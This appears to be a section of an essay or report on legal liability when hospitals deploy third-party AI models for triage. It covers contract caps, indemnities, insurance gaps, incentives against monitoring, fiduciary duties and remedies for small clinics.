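A company that builds on another company's model may owe its customers more than it can recover from its supplier. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls this position the "squeezed middle". A triage company, for example, might promise hospitals a certain accuracy while the model's developer promises it none. The triage company may also be unable to get the information that its customers and regulators demand. Pinsent Masons warns that a company in this position may pass the developer's limits on liability on to its own customers. The hospital would then be squeezed instead, because it cannot contract out of liability for injuring patients through negligence.

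At 50 cents a case, the hospital would pay $60,000 a year in fees for its 120,000 cases. If a bad update leaves a patient with brain damage and a court awards $4 million, a liability cap of one year's fees would let the hospital recover 1.5 per cent of the award from the developer, even if the developer was entirely to blame. An express term in the contract can also restrict the hospital's right to ask an English court for a contribution from the developer.

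Some contracts shift risk from the developer to the deployer. OpenAI's customers must cover its losses from third-party claims about applications the customers build, and the contract's limit on damages does not apply to this obligation. A hospital that built a triage tool on OpenAI's model might have to pay OpenAI's costs if a patient sued OpenAI over the tool.

AI suppliers' contracts are somewhat more one-sided than online software contracts generally, which already favour the supplier. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites TermScout figures showing that 88 per cent of AI suppliers limit their own liability, compared with 81 per cent of online software suppliers generally. Only 38 per cent limit the customer's liability, compared with 44 per cent. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) adds that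 standard indemnities don't usually cover harm that an AI agent does to outsiders, such as biased rejections of job applicants.

Insurance may not cover the losses an AI system causes. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* reports that the policies most relevant to AI suppliers often exclude losses from hallucinations, and that customers can't rely on their own policies instead. A supplier that agreed to give customers better terms might therefore have no money to honour them.

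It is fair for the triage company to bear some of this burden, because it chose to sell a medical product built on a model that came without any promise of accuracy. It should test that product and charge enough to cover the risk. It is harder to justify making the company pay in full for a fault that only the model's developer could have detected. A clause requiring each company to pass on any notice of a fault within an hour would be a modest improvement. It would cost much less than an unlimited indemnity and might prevent the injury.

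### Does monitoring invite lawsuits?

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that tests its model can cite the tests as evidence of care, but the same records may help an injured person prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. In the United States, that knowledge can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive to avoid looking, but regulators push them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regulation of AI development, and considers the problem especially serious there because society relies on developers to discover the risks.

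In Ramakrishnan's view, strict liability would not solve this and might make it worse. If a developer publishes its model's weights, victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used, because no company will have logged the requests. That gives the developer a reason to publish, but under negligence law it also risks a court finding the release careless. Strict liability would remove that restraint, because carelessness would no longer matter.

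Ramakrishnan writes about developers, but a hospital that monitors its model could have the same problem. In the earlier example, the 650 cases flagged each month contained about 12.9 serious errors, and reviewers caught half of them. A patient injured by one of the errors they missed could show the court that an alarm had sounded before the injury. If that evidence more than doubled the patient's chance of winning, the hospital would expect to pay more in damages than it would without a monitor, even though it harmed six or seven fewer patients a month. If reviewers caught only a quarter of the errors, the hospital would expect to pay more if the evidence raised the patient's chance by more than a third.

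The incentive is probably weaker for hospitals than for developers. A hospital already owes its patients a duty of care, and a court may hold its failure to test or keep records against it, as *The T.J. Hooper* and *Keefe* suggest. English courts rarely award damages meant to punish. Monitoring can also produce evidence against the developer, which the hospital will want if it has to share the cost. Hospitals also have reasons unrelated to lawsuits to prevent injuries. These reasons don't help much when a manager believes nobody will ever find out about the errors, which is quite likely when each one looks like an ordinary misjudgement.

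### The argument that ignorance is itself the wrong

The philosopher Lange argues that developers of AI assistants owe fiduciary duties to people who come to rely on those assistants over time. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has discretion over another person's important interests when that person can't adequately protect themselves. In Lange's view, a developer who designs an assistant to appear to act for the user has in effect undertaken to act for the user.

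The duty of care includes an obligation to find things out. A developer that could detect a growing pattern of harm but doesn't look for it has breached this duty, even if nobody could have prevented the harm and all the developer's decisions were correct. The developer has this obligation because it can see patterns across many users, while each user sees only one conversation at a time. By this standard, a developer that avoided testing to keep evidence of a breach out of its records would commit a breach by not testing.

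Fiduciary law normally requires only reasonable inquiry, and a developer could always claim that monitoring was too expensive. Lange therefore proposes that independent reviewers check such claims. The reviewers would have no commercial tie to the developer, would see its monitoring systems and cost estimates, and could publish their findings.

The duties belong to whoever controls the monitoring and the decision to intervene, so the argument covers some deployers, and companies that share control share the duties. The argument fits a company that runs a therapy chatbot with regular users much better than it fits a triage desk, where a patient may use the system once, for five minutes, and without much choice. Lange leaves institutional settings that people don't enter voluntarily for later work. The argument concerns how companies should organise themselves and does not give individuals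 a right to damages.

Hospitals may not need the fiduciary label, however. Lange's argument is persuasive mostly because patients rely on the hospital and can't examine its systems. Negligence law also covers what a defendant should have known, so deliberate ignorance is a poor defence once someone is hurt.

Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that nobody can require an organisation to explain or correct an error it cannot identify. Lange would probably reply that organisations partly choose what they can identify. A hospital is responsible for some of its ignorance if it picked a service without version numbers when a similar one supplied them. If it had no such alternative, it is responsible only for deciding to use the service in high-stakes work.

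### The privacy cost

Detecting degraded states can require a developer to observe users more closely, which Lange accepts gives it power over them. A developer might therefore choose a design that prevents it from seeing conversations. If it does so to protect privacy, its duty of care requires less, but if it does so to avoid learning about harm, it is evading the duty. Lange wants companies to document their reasons so that others can review them.

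A company can easily write down its reasons, but they are hard to verify, and it may have more than one. It is more practical to check whether the company used the least intrusive monitoring methods. Version numbers and reports of server faults reveal nothing about patients. The daily test can use old cases with the names removed. A probe can produce its risk score while the model processes a conversation, so nobody has to read the conversation. Keeping full conversations for years is much more intrusive, though patients may need them to prove a claim.

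The contracts can also restrict the developer. OpenAI's agreement lets it use customers' content only as needed to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Checking for faults arguably counts as providing the service, but a hospital should settle this in writing. If the hospital doesn't want the developer to keep conversations, it has to keep them itself, or nobody will be able to investigate a malfunction.

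Nurses also have an interest in how the hospital tracks overrides. If managers judged nurses by how often they overrule the model, nurses might stop overruling it, and the hospital would lose one of its best signals that the model is degraded. The hospital could avoid this by counting overrides per shift instead of per nurse.

### Making it worthwhile to look

The most direct remedy is to require monitoring before anyone is hurt, as Article 26 of the EU AI Act will do for some deployers. A hospital would then gain nothing by avoiding records, because having none would break the law. Ramakrishnan concludes that developers need such rules, and that independent experts or officials should have the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

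*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes lawsuits as a complement to regulation, not a substitute for it, partly because they deter too little when harm is spread among many victims. A regulator could act on a small rise in the error rate even when no single patient could prove that the rise caused their injury. But rules may lag behind the technology, and a hospital could satisfy a weak rule with a test that detects very little.

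Legislatures could also change what a company has to pay. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer injures someone and either did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or did not hire independent investigators. In the earlier hospital example, if the hospital owed double damages for failing to monitor, an alarm on file would have to quadruple a patient's chance of winning, instead of doubling it, before monitoring increased the hospital's bill. Ramakrishnan doubts that such measures could fully offset the incentive not to look.

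Another approach is to protect companies that monitor in good faith, as American law already does in places. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps certain safety analyses by health-care providers out of lawsuits, and the federal rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. The protection should cover a hospital's later analysis of what went wrong but leave raw records such as alarm logs and version histories available, because patients already struggle to prove a fault that has disappeared. It should not extend to a hospital that ignored its alarms.

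Courts could instead treat the failure to look as a breach in itself. The patient would still have to prove that looking would have prevented the injury, which is difficult if the hospital has no readings. American courts sometimes relax this requirement. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a prescription drug overdose case in which Calabresi, by then a federal judge, wrote that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may conclude that the act caused it.

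That rule would be too generous if courts applied it to every bad rating. Most of the serious errors in the earlier example happened while the system was working normally, so we would not expect a monitor for degraded states to have prevented them. A fairer version would apply only when other evidence, such as a developer's notice or a cluster of complaints, suggested that the system was degraded at the time.

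### Small deployers

A two-doctor clinic can't do what a large hospital does. If it handles 100 cases a month at the hospital's rates and costs, reviewing its alarms would prevent about $645 of harm a month and cost $130. The clinic could therefore justify spending at most $515 a month to run a monitor, compared with $51,500 for the hospital. It also has too few cases to establish a reliable baseline and no power to negotiate with a developer.

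A small clinic can still take simple precautions, such as starting a new session for each patient, using a fixed version of the model, reading the developer's notices and keeping to the uses the developer has tested. A professional body could run one daily test for hundreds of clinics and warn them all when the model fails it. Calabresi's principle puts more of the duty on developers when their customers are small, since those customers can do less to prevent harm. But a patient's injury is just as serious at a small clinic, so a clinic that can't obtain a tested system or arrange a fallback should not use a model to decide who needs urgent care.

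### Firms that are both developer and deployer

When a company trains a model and offers it directly to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health, the reasons for dividing the duty no longer apply. The same company can read the hidden states, fix the fault and withdraw the service, and it has no supplier to blame. But there is no hospital to run its own tests and complain about the results, so the company's deployment team has to do that work. The team also needs the authority to stop the service even when growth staff object. Lange recommends a similar separation between teams that pursue engagement and teams whose decisions affect users, along with independent review.

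A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can read the hidden states itself, and nobody can update the model without its knowledge. But it may know little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not know that the hospital is using it, so neither can count on a warning from the other. Such a hospital takes on most of the developer's share of the monitoring. Before choosing this arrangement to save on fees, it should check that it employs someone who can do the work.
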